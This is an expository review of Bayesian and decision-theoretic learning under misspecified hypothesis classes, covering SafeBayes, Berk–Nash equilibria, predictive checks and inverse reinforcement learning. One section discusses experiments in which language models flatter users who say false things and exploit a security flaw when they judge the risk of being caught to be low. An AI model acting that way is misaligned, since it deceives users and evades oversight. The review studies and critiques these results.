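Their repair is the one that Jewson describes for overconfident learners, raising the likelihood to a power η below one. The difficulty is choosing η, which they call the learning rate, without knowing the truth. Their method, SafeBayes, works as follows:

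1. Take a list of candidate rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, calculate the weights that this rate would give from the earlier data.
3. Score the rate by the log-loss to expect from a single hypothesis drawn at random according to those weights.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total score.

The third step matters most because, if the learner scored each rate by the log-loss of its mixture prediction, hypercompression would make a rate near one look good. A single hypothesis drawn at random gets no benefit from averaging, so its score is low only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well on their own.

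Grünwald and van Ommen also explain why a low enough rate works. Write f* for the true density of the data, f_θ for the density under hypothesis θ, and f_best for the density under the closest hypothesis. Updating at rate η gives exactly the same weights as ordinary updating on a new class whose members are

f* · (f_θ / f_best)^η.

For the closest hypothesis, the ratio is one and the new density is f*, so the new class is correctly specified. In this setting, if η is below a critical value, every member of the new class is a legitimate density, with a total probability of at most one. The usual convergence theorems then apply, though convergence is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

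In the experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as the control to come close to its accuracy, as one would expect when half of SafeBayes's observations carry almost no information. It was only slightly worse than standard updating when the hypothesis class was correct. According to the paper's supplementary material, SafeBayes can't handle every problem misspecification causes.

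SafeBayes improves the learner by concentrating weight on the single best hypothesis, which brings its predictions back towards the class and gives up the advantage of the mixture. The predictively oriented rule instead spreads weight across hypotheses to keep that advantage. It is the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate probabilities, while SafeBayes is better for someone who wants the most accurate member of the class. More compute doesn't determine which of these goals to choose.

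### A learner that never recovers

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves that, for a different problem, the learner can stay on bad hypotheses forever. The learner has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that label each example 0 or 1. The first is wrong, say, 20% of the time, and the others 30%. These worse classifiers are always right on easy examples and guess at random, independently of each other, on hard ones. Random guesses are wrong half the time, so 60% of the examples must be hard to give these classifiers an error rate of 30%.

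After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 200 mistakes. The learner's probability model assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example, so these mistakes lower the good classifier's log-likelihood by about 722 bits. A bad classifier guesses all 600 hard examples correctly with probability only 2^(−600), but the list is infinite, so some classifier among roughly the first 2^600 probably makes no mistakes. Grünwald and Langford's prior decreases slowly along the list, so it penalizes a classifier that far down by only a little over 600 bits. The lucky classifier therefore scores around 100 bits better than the good one, and the gap grows with more data.

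The classifier that has made no mistakes so far keeps changing as new examples arrive, but each replacement is just as bad. In the limit of large samples, the learner is wrong at least 30% of the time, minus an arbitrarily small margin. The proof covers any error rate for the bad classifiers below H(μ)/2, where μ is the good classifier's error rate and H(μ) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin with that bias. The gap between the learner's error rate and the best classifier's can be as large as 0.16, which occurs when the best classifier errs 20% of the time and the learner 36%. The result holds for any prior weight below one on the good classifier.

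This doesn't contradict the theorems on concentration around the closest hypothesis, because they require the class to be simple enough or convex, and Grünwald and Langford's class is neither. Adding all the mixtures would make the class convex, but they point out that the closest mixture in KL divergence may misclassify more examples than the best single classifier does.

More compute would not help this learner, because the proof already assumes that it calculates its posterior exactly. Grünwald and Langford show that a simpler learner does converge to the best error rate. It picks the classifier with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty for low prior weight. The penalty is √((ln(1/P) + ln m)/2m), where P is the classifier's prior weight and m is the number of examples. At 1,000 examples, a classifier 2^600 places down the list has a penalty of about 0.46, which more than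 offsets the advantage of its perfect record.

The construction is artificial, and Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have rarely turned classifiers with 0-or-1 outputs into probability models in this way. They suspect that similar cases exist for neural networks but did not construct one.

### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must output a member of its class. The Bayesian average is usually improper, because it falls outside the class. In some problems, improper learners can learn much faster than proper ones. *Logistic Regression* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2018) proves this for the widely used statistical method in its title.

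Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. Each hypothesis is a vector of weights, and a bound B on the vector's length limits how extreme its predictions can be. In each round the learner sees some inputs, gives a probability and then learns the outcome. Its regret is its total log-loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight.

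Hazan and colleagues had proved in 2014 that, once B is at least of the order of log n, no proper learner can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √n over n rounds. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that their proof exploits misspecification. Foster and his co-authors' improper learner has a regret of at most

5D · log(BRn/D + e),

where D is the number of adjustable weights, R bounds the length of the input vector, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The bound holds for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, so the truth need not be in the class. With D = 10, B = 20 and R = 1, it is about 725 nats for a million rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would add only 230 nats to it, but would multiply √n by ten.

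The algorithm is a form of Bayesian averaging that keeps a posterior over all the allowed weights and predicts with the posterior average of the probabilities they give. An average of S-shaped curves is generally not a curve of the same family, so the learner's predictions generally fall outside its class. The proof uses the same property of log-loss as the short argument for finite classes above. Foster and colleagues also adapt the method to a fixed dataset of n independent examples, where the expected loss exceeds the best hypothesis's by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. According to *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019), the rate for proper learners in that setting is either BR/√n or D·e^(BR)/n, and the constant in the second is prohibitive when B is large.

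The theorem guarantees only that an improper learner quickly comes to predict about as well as the best member of the class. The learner can predict better than that member only if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth.

### How far averaging can go

Compute makes a difference here, because a learner short of it might have to use a single hypothesis where one with more could average. Foster and his co-authors' averages take a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem, but they call their method "not a practical algorithm". *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives a method that needs less compute. It refits a single list of weights before each prediction, adding the new input to the data twice, once with each possible outcome. The weights then depend on the input whose outcome is being predicted, which makes the overall rule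 improper without any averaging.

Language models provide a modern example of using compute to average predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how to use unlimited compute with a fixed amount of text. The researchers trained several copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, then averaged the copies' outputs. As they added copies, the loss approached a lower limit than the one they estimated for a single, ever-larger model. They averaged the models' raw scores rather than their probabilities, so the result was not strictly a mixture. Some of the gain may also come from averaging out random variation between training runs, which helps even when one model could have made the same prediction.

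The class still limits which mixtures a learner can reach. Averaging 0.25 and 0.75 can never give a forecast of 0.9. The newcomer from the first section has hypotheses only about the colour and softness of papayas, and can average their forecasts. If all four combinations of colour and softness are equally common, an even mixture halves the loss, from 0.22 nats per papaya to 0.11. The mixture correctly gives a soft green papaya a 50% chance of tasting good, but it still gives a soft orange one 80%. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the best mixture beats every member of the class but the truth still lies outside the set of mixtures. The orchard also matters, but the newcomer cannot learn this by averaging, because none of the forecasts being averaged depends on it.

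The learner's choices do not affect the data in these results, so the results give no evidence that it would find a loophole in its reward. Its best guesses in the regression experiment were poor, so even a decision based directly on its predictions could be poor.

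## Following the loop when its actions produce its data

A learner that acts chooses part of its own evidence. A shop that charges £10 sees how many people buy at £10, but can only guess from its model how many would buy at £2. The learners in the last two sections did not influence their evidence, so the closest hypothesis depended only on the truth and the hypothesis class. Here it also depends on what the learner does.

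Esponda and Pouzo write K(θ, a) for the KL divergence of hypothesis θ when the learner takes action a. If σ(a) is the share of the time it spends on each action, the closest hypotheses are those that minimise

Σ σ(a) · K(θ, a),

summed over the actions. When the class contains the true process, that process has zero divergence under every action, so it is always among the closest. In a misspecified class, one hypothesis may fit best while the learner behaves one way and another when it behaves differently. Beliefs then affect actions, which affect the data, which affect beliefs.

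### Where the loop can come to rest

Esponda and Pouzo introduced the idea of a stable point in this loop in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of action shares σ for which some belief meets two conditions:

1. Every action the learner uses has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that are closest when the learner acts according to σ.

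If the learner's behaviour converges to a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the learner takes the same action nearly every time, its data look like data from that action alone. By the same reasoning as in Berk's theorem, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit those data best. The learner always chooses the best action under its current beliefs, and this remains true in the limit.

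Sometimes the learner keeps switching between actions while the share of each converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that those shares also form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided that all the closest hypotheses give the same predictions for the actions in use.

The theorem requires that no hypothesis rule out an outcome that can happen. In a counterexample from the 2014 paper, one hypothesis makes action A the best choice but gives zero probability to an outcome that follows A a quarter of the time. Taking A soon refutes this hypothesis, while avoiding A makes it the best fit, so there is no equilibrium. A Bayesian learner that tried A would still settle on the other action, because the hypothesis's weight would fall to zero once the outcome occurred and could not recover.

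Esponda and Pouzo use the idea of a rationalizable action to study behaviour that may never settle. Their procedure starts with all the actions and removes those that would not be the best choice under beliefs fitted to any mix of the remaining actions. It repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove, and the actions left are rationalizable. With probability one, every action the learner takes infinitely often is rationalizable.

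### A monopolist that never settles on a price

Esponda and Pouzo's main example follows one that Yaw Nyarko published in 1991. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It believes that average sales are α − β × price, and it has to learn α and β. The true values are 42 and 4, so at a price of 2 it sells 34 units on average, for revenue of 68, and at a price of 10 it sells 2 units, for revenue of 20. But the monopolist considers only values of α from 33 to 40 and β from 3 to 3.5, which excludes the true values.

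Suppose the learner always charges 2. Only α = 40 and β = 3 give the 34 sales it observes. With those values, it predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, several pairs of values give the 2 sales it observes. All of them imply revenue between 53.6 and 60 at a price of 2, compared with 20 at a price of 10, so it cuts the price again.

The only equilibrium mixes the two prices. Let σ be the share of the time that the monopolist charges 10. When σ is small, the closest hypothesis has α = 40 and

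β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ).

The monopolist expects the same revenue from both prices only if α = 12β, which gives β = 10/3 and σ = 1/36. If it has charged 10 less often than this, its best-fitting hypothesis predicts more revenue at 10, and if it has charged 10 more often, its best-fitting hypothesis predicts more revenue at 2. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the share of periods in which it charges 10 converges to 1/36, even though the monopolist never settles on one price.

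At this point the monopolist expects to earn 66.67 at either price. It actually earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, which averages 66.67 over 36 periods. Its total income matches its forecasts because small underestimates at the low price cancel out a large overestimate at the high one. The monopolist would earn more if it always charged the low price of 2, but no amount of calculation with its own hypotheses will lead it to do so.

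### How exact reasoning can entrench a mistake

Better inference can also lead a learner away from a good action. Esponda and Pouzo describe an overconfident worker, a special case of a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. The worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker is certain of an ability level that is too high and learns only about the return.

Suppose a worker's true ability is 1 but the worker is sure it is 2. Average output is the return multiplied by the sum of ability and effort. The true return is 1, and an effort of a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals the return. A worker who starts with the correct return chooses an effort of 1, expects an output of 3 and gets 2 on average. Still sure that ability is 2, the worker concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts effort to 2/3. Average output at that effort implies a return of 0.625, so the worker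 cuts effort again. Effort eventually settles at about 0.62, whereas a worker who never updated would have stayed at the best level of 1.

At an effort of 0.62, the worker expects an average output of 1.62 and gets exactly that, so more data at that effort can't reveal the mistake. Beliefs are self-confirming when the results of acting on them don't contradict them.

Economists first studied self-confirming beliefs in people whose models were correct, like the newcomer who has thought of orchards but has only ever bought from one. Trying something new can correct such a belief. But the overconfident worker could try several levels of effort and would only reach another compromise value for the return.

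A learner with more compute might plan further ahead and take some actions in order to learn from them. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, whose 2021 results Esponda and Pouzo review, show that it may still stop experimenting. They consider an action that is strictly the best under every belief that fits the data from that action. If the learner starts with beliefs close enough to those, it converges on the action with high probability, even if it plans ahead. The action's apparent advantage outweighs the expected benefit of experimenting, and taking the action produces more data that support it. In other problems, planning ahead keeps a learner experimenting when a short-sighted one would have stopped. But the learner estimates the value of an experiment using its own hypotheses, so a bad hypothesis class can make it undervalue informative experiments.

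### Picking a hypothesis at random

Many practical learning programs do not take the best action under their current beliefs. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. This makes an unsure learner experiment without a long calculation of what each experiment is worth.

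Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens with two hypotheses that may both be wrong. If the hypotheses recommend different actions, there are three main possibilities:

- Each hypothesis fits better than its rival on data from the action it recommends. The learner becomes certain of one of them, partly by luck, and may take the worse action forever.
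- One hypothesis fits better whatever the learner does, and the learner becomes certain of it.
- Each hypothesis fits worse than its rival on data from the action it recommends. The learner's beliefs never settle, and it keeps switching.

Suppose a firm's average sales are 15 − 2 × price, but the firm is sure that each extra pound on the price loses it only one sale. It considers two hypotheses. If sales are 12 − price, the best price is £6, and if they are 8 − price, the best price is £4. When the firm charges £6, it sells 3 units on average, which is closer to the second hypothesis's prediction of 2 than to the first's prediction of 6. When it charges £4, it sells 7 on average, which is closer to the first hypothesis's prediction of 8 than to the second's prediction of 4, so charging either price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which the other price is best. In the long run the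 firm charges each price half the time and earns £23 on average, although it would earn £28 by staying at £4.

Dai and colleagues show that this endless switching can happen when a firm underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. A firm that overestimates this sensitivity eventually settles on one price, though that price may be wrong.

Whether the learner settles or keeps switching depends on how its hypotheses relate to the truth. A different decision rule changes how often the learner takes each action, but the tendency to settle or switch remains as long as the rule gives both actions some chance. Adding wrong hypotheses is also unlikely to keep the learner using many of them. If the hypotheses err somewhat symmetrically, Dai and colleagues expect a learner with a long list of them to end up using only one or a few.

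### Language models as misspecified agents

Xu and colleagues use rationalizable actions to explain why language models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In their model, an agent either agrees with the user or corrects them, and the user approves with probability p_S if it agrees and p_H if it corrects. The agent's hypotheses have a single parameter θ and set these probabilities to θ and 1 − θ respectively, so the agent can't represent a user who usually likes both answers, or neither.

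If the agent agrees in a share π of its answers, the closest hypothesis is

θ = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and the agent prefers to agree when this is above one half. Leaving aside chances of exactly 50%, there are four regions.

| True chances of approval | What the misspecified agent does | What an agent that knows both chances does |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 50%, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
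| Correcting above 50%, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Settles on either, depending on its history | Takes the answer with the higher chance |
| Both below 50% | Keeps switching | Takes the answer with the higher chance |

Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that corrections would get only 40%. It will keep agreeing as long as corrections make up less than 20% of the answers it has learned from. To change this agent's behavior, users have to reject sycophantic answers more than half the time, even if they already reward honesty more than sycophancy.

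This agent shows a gap in the practical test of misspecification that Xu and colleagues propose, which checks whether each action has some hypothesis that fits it. Their sycophancy model passes, since some value of θ fits the approval rate for agreeing and some value fits the rate for correcting. But the model is misspecified unless p_S and p_H add up to one, because otherwise no single value of θ fits both rates.

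The researchers tested six models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. In each round a simulated user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a random score of 0 or 1. The prompt told the model to maximise its score and showed it the last ten rounds. For each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, the researchers ran 50 rounds with each of ten random seeds, and measured behaviour over the final fifth of the rounds.

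The results broadly matched the four regions. Models rarely agreed when only corrections scored well and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. They varied widely from run to run when both scored well and switched most often when both scored badly.

However, a learner with a correct hypothesis class could produce much the same pattern. It might estimate the two chances separately, remember only the last ten rounds, and assume 50% for any answer it hasn't tried in that time. If agreeing scores 80% of the time, this learner will often keep agreeing and never discover that correcting scores 90%. If both answers score badly, it will keep switching between them. The experiment can't distinguish this learner from a misspecified one, because the researchers compared the models with an agent that already knew the chances.

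In a second experiment, on deception, the model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting the flaw has a higher average score than reporting it only if the risk of being caught is below 45%. In theory, an agent that can't assign a risk above 10% always exploits the flaw. If the true risk is 80%, it loses an average of 60 points a round while predicting a gain of 80.

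If the agent considers risks both above and below 45%, it may stay honest or try deception, depending on its beliefs. Honest behaviour produces no evidence about the risk, whether or not the true risk is among those the agent considers. Self-confirming beliefs therefore explain the result without any misspecification.

Xu and colleagues created the agents with prompts. One prompt described the model as optimistic, put the risk below 10%, and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Models with this prompt exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when the game always caught them. Another prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety the model's highest priority. Models with that prompt almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk. These results are good evidence that the models followed their instructions, but they provide little evidence about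 beliefs that a model cannot revise, since a different prompt would have changed the beliefs in this experiment.

The larger claim, that the theory explains failures caused by training, remains untested because the researchers changed no model's parameters. They treated the ten rounds in the prompt as the agent's evidence, citing earlier work in which language models learn from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way. But they recorded only the models' choices, so we don't know whether any model held beliefs like θ or had a hypothesis class that left out users who like both answers. Ten rounds are also too few for theorems about unlimited data to be very informative. Reinforcement learning, which need not use such hypotheses, would tend towards honesty whenever p_H is higher than p_S, as long as the program kept trying both answers.

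Xu and colleagues propose making AI systems safe by restricting what they can believe, for example with a component that can't estimate the risk of being caught as lower than some floor. In their model, this works if the floor is above the risk at which deception stops being worthwhile. But that threshold depends on the stakes. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 45% to 90%, and a floor of 50% would no longer prevent deception. The restriction's reliability therefore depends on how accurately the designers model what the system stands to gain.

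### Betting against someone who controls the coin

Rohin Shah has described a game in which a learner with a fixed hypothesis class keeps losing money however much it updates. In each round, a bettor picks heads or tails, winning $2 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The bettor thinks the coin has some fixed bias and expects to learn it, but an opponent controls how the coin lands and always makes the bettor lose.

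If the bettor starts with no preference and picks heads, the coin lands tails. The bettor now leans towards tails, and the coin lands heads. The results keep alternating, so the bettor becomes nearly certain that the coin is fair. After 1,000 rounds, a bettor who started with equal weight on every bias thinks the chance of heads is 50%, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. The bettor expects to gain ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on the next bet, but has lost $1,000 so far.

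The bettor will never quit, even if the rules allow it, because another round looks worthwhile under every belief within the class. Whatever the coin's bias, one side has at least a 50% chance, so betting on the likelier side always seems worth at least $0.50. Shah notes that adding a noise parameter sometimes helps with misspecification, but the bias is already a kind of noise parameter and doesn't help here.

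The opponent has an advantage because the bettor's hypothesis class doesn't include opponents. Exact calculation can even make the bettor easier to beat, because an opponent who had to fix the coin before seeing the bet could run the same calculation and predict which side the bettor would choose. Picking sides at random would defeat this opponent, but the bettor's hypotheses give no reason to do that when one side looks better. The bettor could add opponents to its class, but representing an opponent as complex as the bettor itself is a harder problem.

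Another approach is to allow for the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, analyses players who do this. They value each action by its worst case, with a penalty for straying too far from one of their hypotheses. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, the value of an action under a single hypothesis is

−λ log E[e^(−payoff/λ)],

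where E is the average under that hypothesis, and a lower λ means more caution. For a bettor who thinks the coin is fair, this value becomes negative when λ is below about 2.1. Such a bettor would refuse to play without ever having thought of a rigged coin, but would also refuse an honest game worth $0.50 a round.

Formenti finds that more informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that can be stable, but that greater caution has no such general effect. The thesis covers only stable outcomes and doesn't model how players reach them. In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, an agent is cautious because the truth may be missing from its models, and it becomes less cautious when one of them has explained past observations well. Its behaviour can cycle as a result.

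In Shah's game, the effect of experience would depend on what the bettor checked. Heads come up half the time, as they would with a fair coin. But a bettor facing a fair coin would lose 20 bets in a row only about once in a million attempts.

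## Testing whether the true environment is missing from the class

The bettor in the rigged game could have noticed the problem from a long losing streak, although updating would never have revealed it. A learner or its builders can look for other gaps in its hypothesis class in the same way, by checking whether the data would be surprising under every hypothesis in the class.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

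The usual method is a posterior predictive check. The learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, uses it to simulate a dataset as large as the real one, and calculates a summary of that dataset, called a test statistic. It repeats this many times, then calculates the same statistic on the real data. The check fails if the real value is far out in the tail of the simulated values.

Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but all the learner's hypotheses treat the flips as independent with a fixed chance of heads. After 100 flips, the learner has seen 50 heads. Most of its simulated datasets contain between 36 and 64 heads, so the number of heads passes the check. It was almost certain to pass because the learner had fitted its weights to that number.

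However, the real dataset has 100 runs, or unbroken series of the same result, while the simulated datasets have about 50 each, give or take five. The fitted model would produce 100 runs about once in 10^30 datasets.

The learner would not have detected the problem from its own log-loss. Its closest hypothesis, a fair coin, loses 0.69 nats per flip relative to the truth, far more than any of the wrong coin hypotheses in the earlier sections. But 0.69 nats per flip is also the expected log-loss when the coin really is fair.

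A check can only detect misspecification that its statistic is sensitive to. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes this point about a new family of Bayesian methods, and suggests letting the modelled average and spread vary with the inputs in regression. Checking the spread separately for different inputs would have exposed the misspecification in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, where half the observations had no noise.

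*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses predictive checks to test statistical programs written by language models, which can run without errors and still describe the data wrongly. Its benchmark has 20 specifications covering 14 types of misspecification. The paper proves that if the value of a chosen statistic in the real data is far enough into the tail of the program's predictions, the check will flag the program after enough simulations. More compute estimates that tail more precisely but doesn't change the statistic, so a million simulations of the number of heads would not reveal that the coin alternates.

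The result also depends on which part of the model generates the simulated data. Many models explain each observation with hidden variables and assume a distribution for them. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) replaces that distribution with an average of what the model infers about the hidden variables from real data. In one experiment the assumed distribution was wrong, but data simulated from this average still looked realistic, while the other kinds of simulated data almost always failed their checks. Passing the check is enough if the goal is realistic samples, but it doesn't show that the assumed distribution was right.

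*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a learner may fail a test because its hypotheses are wrong or because it calculated its posterior badly. More compute can help separate these causes, because a failure that persists after a more exact calculation points to the hypotheses. A pass is not conclusive either, because a faulty calculation that puts all the weight on the single best-fitting hypothesis might pass perfectly, according to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

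Even a clear failure gives little guidance on what to add to the class. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a partial remedy. If its test finds misspecification, the learner can switch to the predictively oriented rule described earlier, which keeps a useful mixture of hypotheses. Unlike a predictive check, this test assumes that observations are independent given the inputs, so it isn't suited to the alternating coin.

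### When no test can settle the matter

Sometimes no statistic can show whether the true environment is missing from the class, however much compute the learner has. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) proves that a learner cannot in general verify realizability from a finite sample.

In his construction, the learner sees inputs drawn evenly from a huge set, each with a label of 0 or 1. Its class contains one hypothesis, which always predicts ½. An adversary secretly tosses a coin to choose between two worlds:

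- The labels are random, with a 50% chance of 1 whatever the input. No predictor can beat ½, so the class is realizable.
- A fixed rule determines every label. The adversary picks this rule at random from all the possible ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the inputs. A perfect predictor exists, and the learner's hypothesis misses it by an average squared error of ¼.

The rule assigns each input its own random label, so if no input appears twice, the labels look like independent fair coin flips in both worlds. An algorithm can distinguish the worlds only if an input repeats. With 1,000 observations and a billion possible inputs, the chance of any repeat is about 0.05%, so no algorithm can identify the world correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. The adversary can bring this limit as close to 50% as it likes by using a larger set of inputs.

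The obstacle disappears if the learner can reset the environment and see the same input again. It could then request ten labels for that input, which would all agree under the fixed rule but would agree with probability only 1/512 if the labels were random.

Jiang points out that resetting is probably available only in simulators, and that what counts as the same input depends on how much the reset restores. A program that copies a video game's entire memory also copies its random number generator, so the game will always continue the same way from that copy. By that standard the game has no randomness, although a player who sees only the screen could never predict everything it does.

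Whether a class is misspecified can therefore depend on where we draw the line between the learner and its environment. The hypothesis that half of all papayas taste good is exactly right for a newcomer who sees only colour and softness, but wrong if the input also includes the orchard.

Jiang's theorem covers the worst case, in which the missing rule has no pattern. The alternating coin also never repeats a moment in time, but its rule is simple enough that counting runs can reveal it. The theorem rules out a test that works for every possible gap, but still allows many tests that detect particular gaps.

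He also shows that some guarantees for reinforcement learning still hold under weaker assumptions that concern only averages over the data, which a learner can estimate by sampling. Checking these assumptions for every function in the class and every relevant way of behaving would take a great deal of computation, so more compute would directly help.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

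The problem is especially serious when a program has to infer someone's goals, because it never observes them directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. This requires a model of how people turn goals into actions. If that model is wrong, the program may infer the wrong goals and still predict the actions well.

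Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans have argued that this can happen even when the error is small. Suppose someone does dull work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. The theory that this person likes dull work is right 99% of the time. A theory that identifies the real goal but gets two days wrong is right 98% of the time, so a program that selects for accuracy picks the wrong theory. The mistake becomes visible only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

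They also simulated a program observing someone who put off a task until the ninth and last possible day. The program modeled people as rational apart from some random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished the task on day nine, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A version that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

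Observing more behaviour may not settle the question. A smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances might value smoking or might be addicted, and both theories can predict the same choices. Testing the theories' predictions against those choices can't distinguish them, so the program needs some other source of information about how values relate to behaviour.

Two recent papers each address a particular error of this kind that the researchers had already thought of. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error assumed that people's way of acting stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider decisions based on information missing from the dataset, such as something a doctor saw but nobody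 recorded. They developed an algorithm to estimate how much information might be missing, and tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data.

### How much error a model of the person can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. They assume unlimited data and a program that finds a reward function which, under its model of the person, reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. A predictive check on that behaviour would therefore always pass. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

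| Assumed model of the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None, and even a correct model can't guarantee the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational: the better an action's long-run value, the more likely the person is to take it, by an exponential formula | Any, provided the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is |
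| Maximum causal entropy: trades reward against keeping actions random | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards) or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. Suppose someone values a pear at 1.5 apples but halves the value of anything that comes tomorrow. A pear tomorrow is worth 0.75 apples to them, so they usually take an apple today. A program that assumes a discount of only 10% a day can fit the same choices by valuing a pear at 0.83 apples. If both fruits are available today, it will serve an apple, even though the person prefers the pear.

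Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they require an exact match, and that a slightly wrong discount rate would presumably give a similar ranking. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead examines how large the error in the reward can be when the model of the person is nearly right.

For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a worst case in which a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

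They get a better result by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as some reward rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. If c measures how strong the concavity is, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

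A better model of the person then lowers the upper bound on the error. When the discount rate is wrong, the divergence itself is also at most a multiple of the difference between the two rates, but that multiple can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50 nats, while a model that guesses evenly among the five actions is off by at most 1.6. The formula is more useful for showing that the error shrinks with the difference than for estimating how large the error is.

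Their experiments fit the optimistic view. In small grid worlds, a simulated person overestimated their control or cared too much about the near future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the simulated pilot misjudged the engine or was still learning. Small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a program to imitate ten human players and treated it as the true person. They then mixed its behaviour into a near-optimal pilot's, and the inferred reward improved as the share of human behaviour rose.

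These tests are fairly easy, since the unknown reward in each one was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Mixing in the true behaviour also guarantees that the model improves, whereas someone building a real model may not know which changes bring it closer to the person. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its assumption fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

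Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Under that measure, multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far from the original, even though its ranking of policies is unchanged. A tiny reward function and its negative count as close, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Using distances designed to avoid these problems, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This is compatible with the good results in the landing game, since they claim only that such errors can happen. But it means that accurate predictions of behaviour don't guarantee that the inferred goals are correct.

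### A robot that doubts all its explanations

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector for one such gap. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to correct it. The robot's hypotheses are different weightings of its features, such as the cup's distance from the table. The person might want the cup further from their body, a distance the robot has no feature for. Their push may also lower the cup slightly, and an ordinary learner would then conclude that they want it nearer the table.

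The new method compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person only wanted the cup lower, pushing straight down would have been easier. The robot's confidence that the push makes sense in its own terms is

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can apply force. For a seven-jointed arm and a push with a squared size of 10, β is 3.5 if a push of size 9 would have been enough, and 0.44 if 2 would have been. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns something it knows about, and learns less when that probability is low. At zero, it doesn't change its objective at all.

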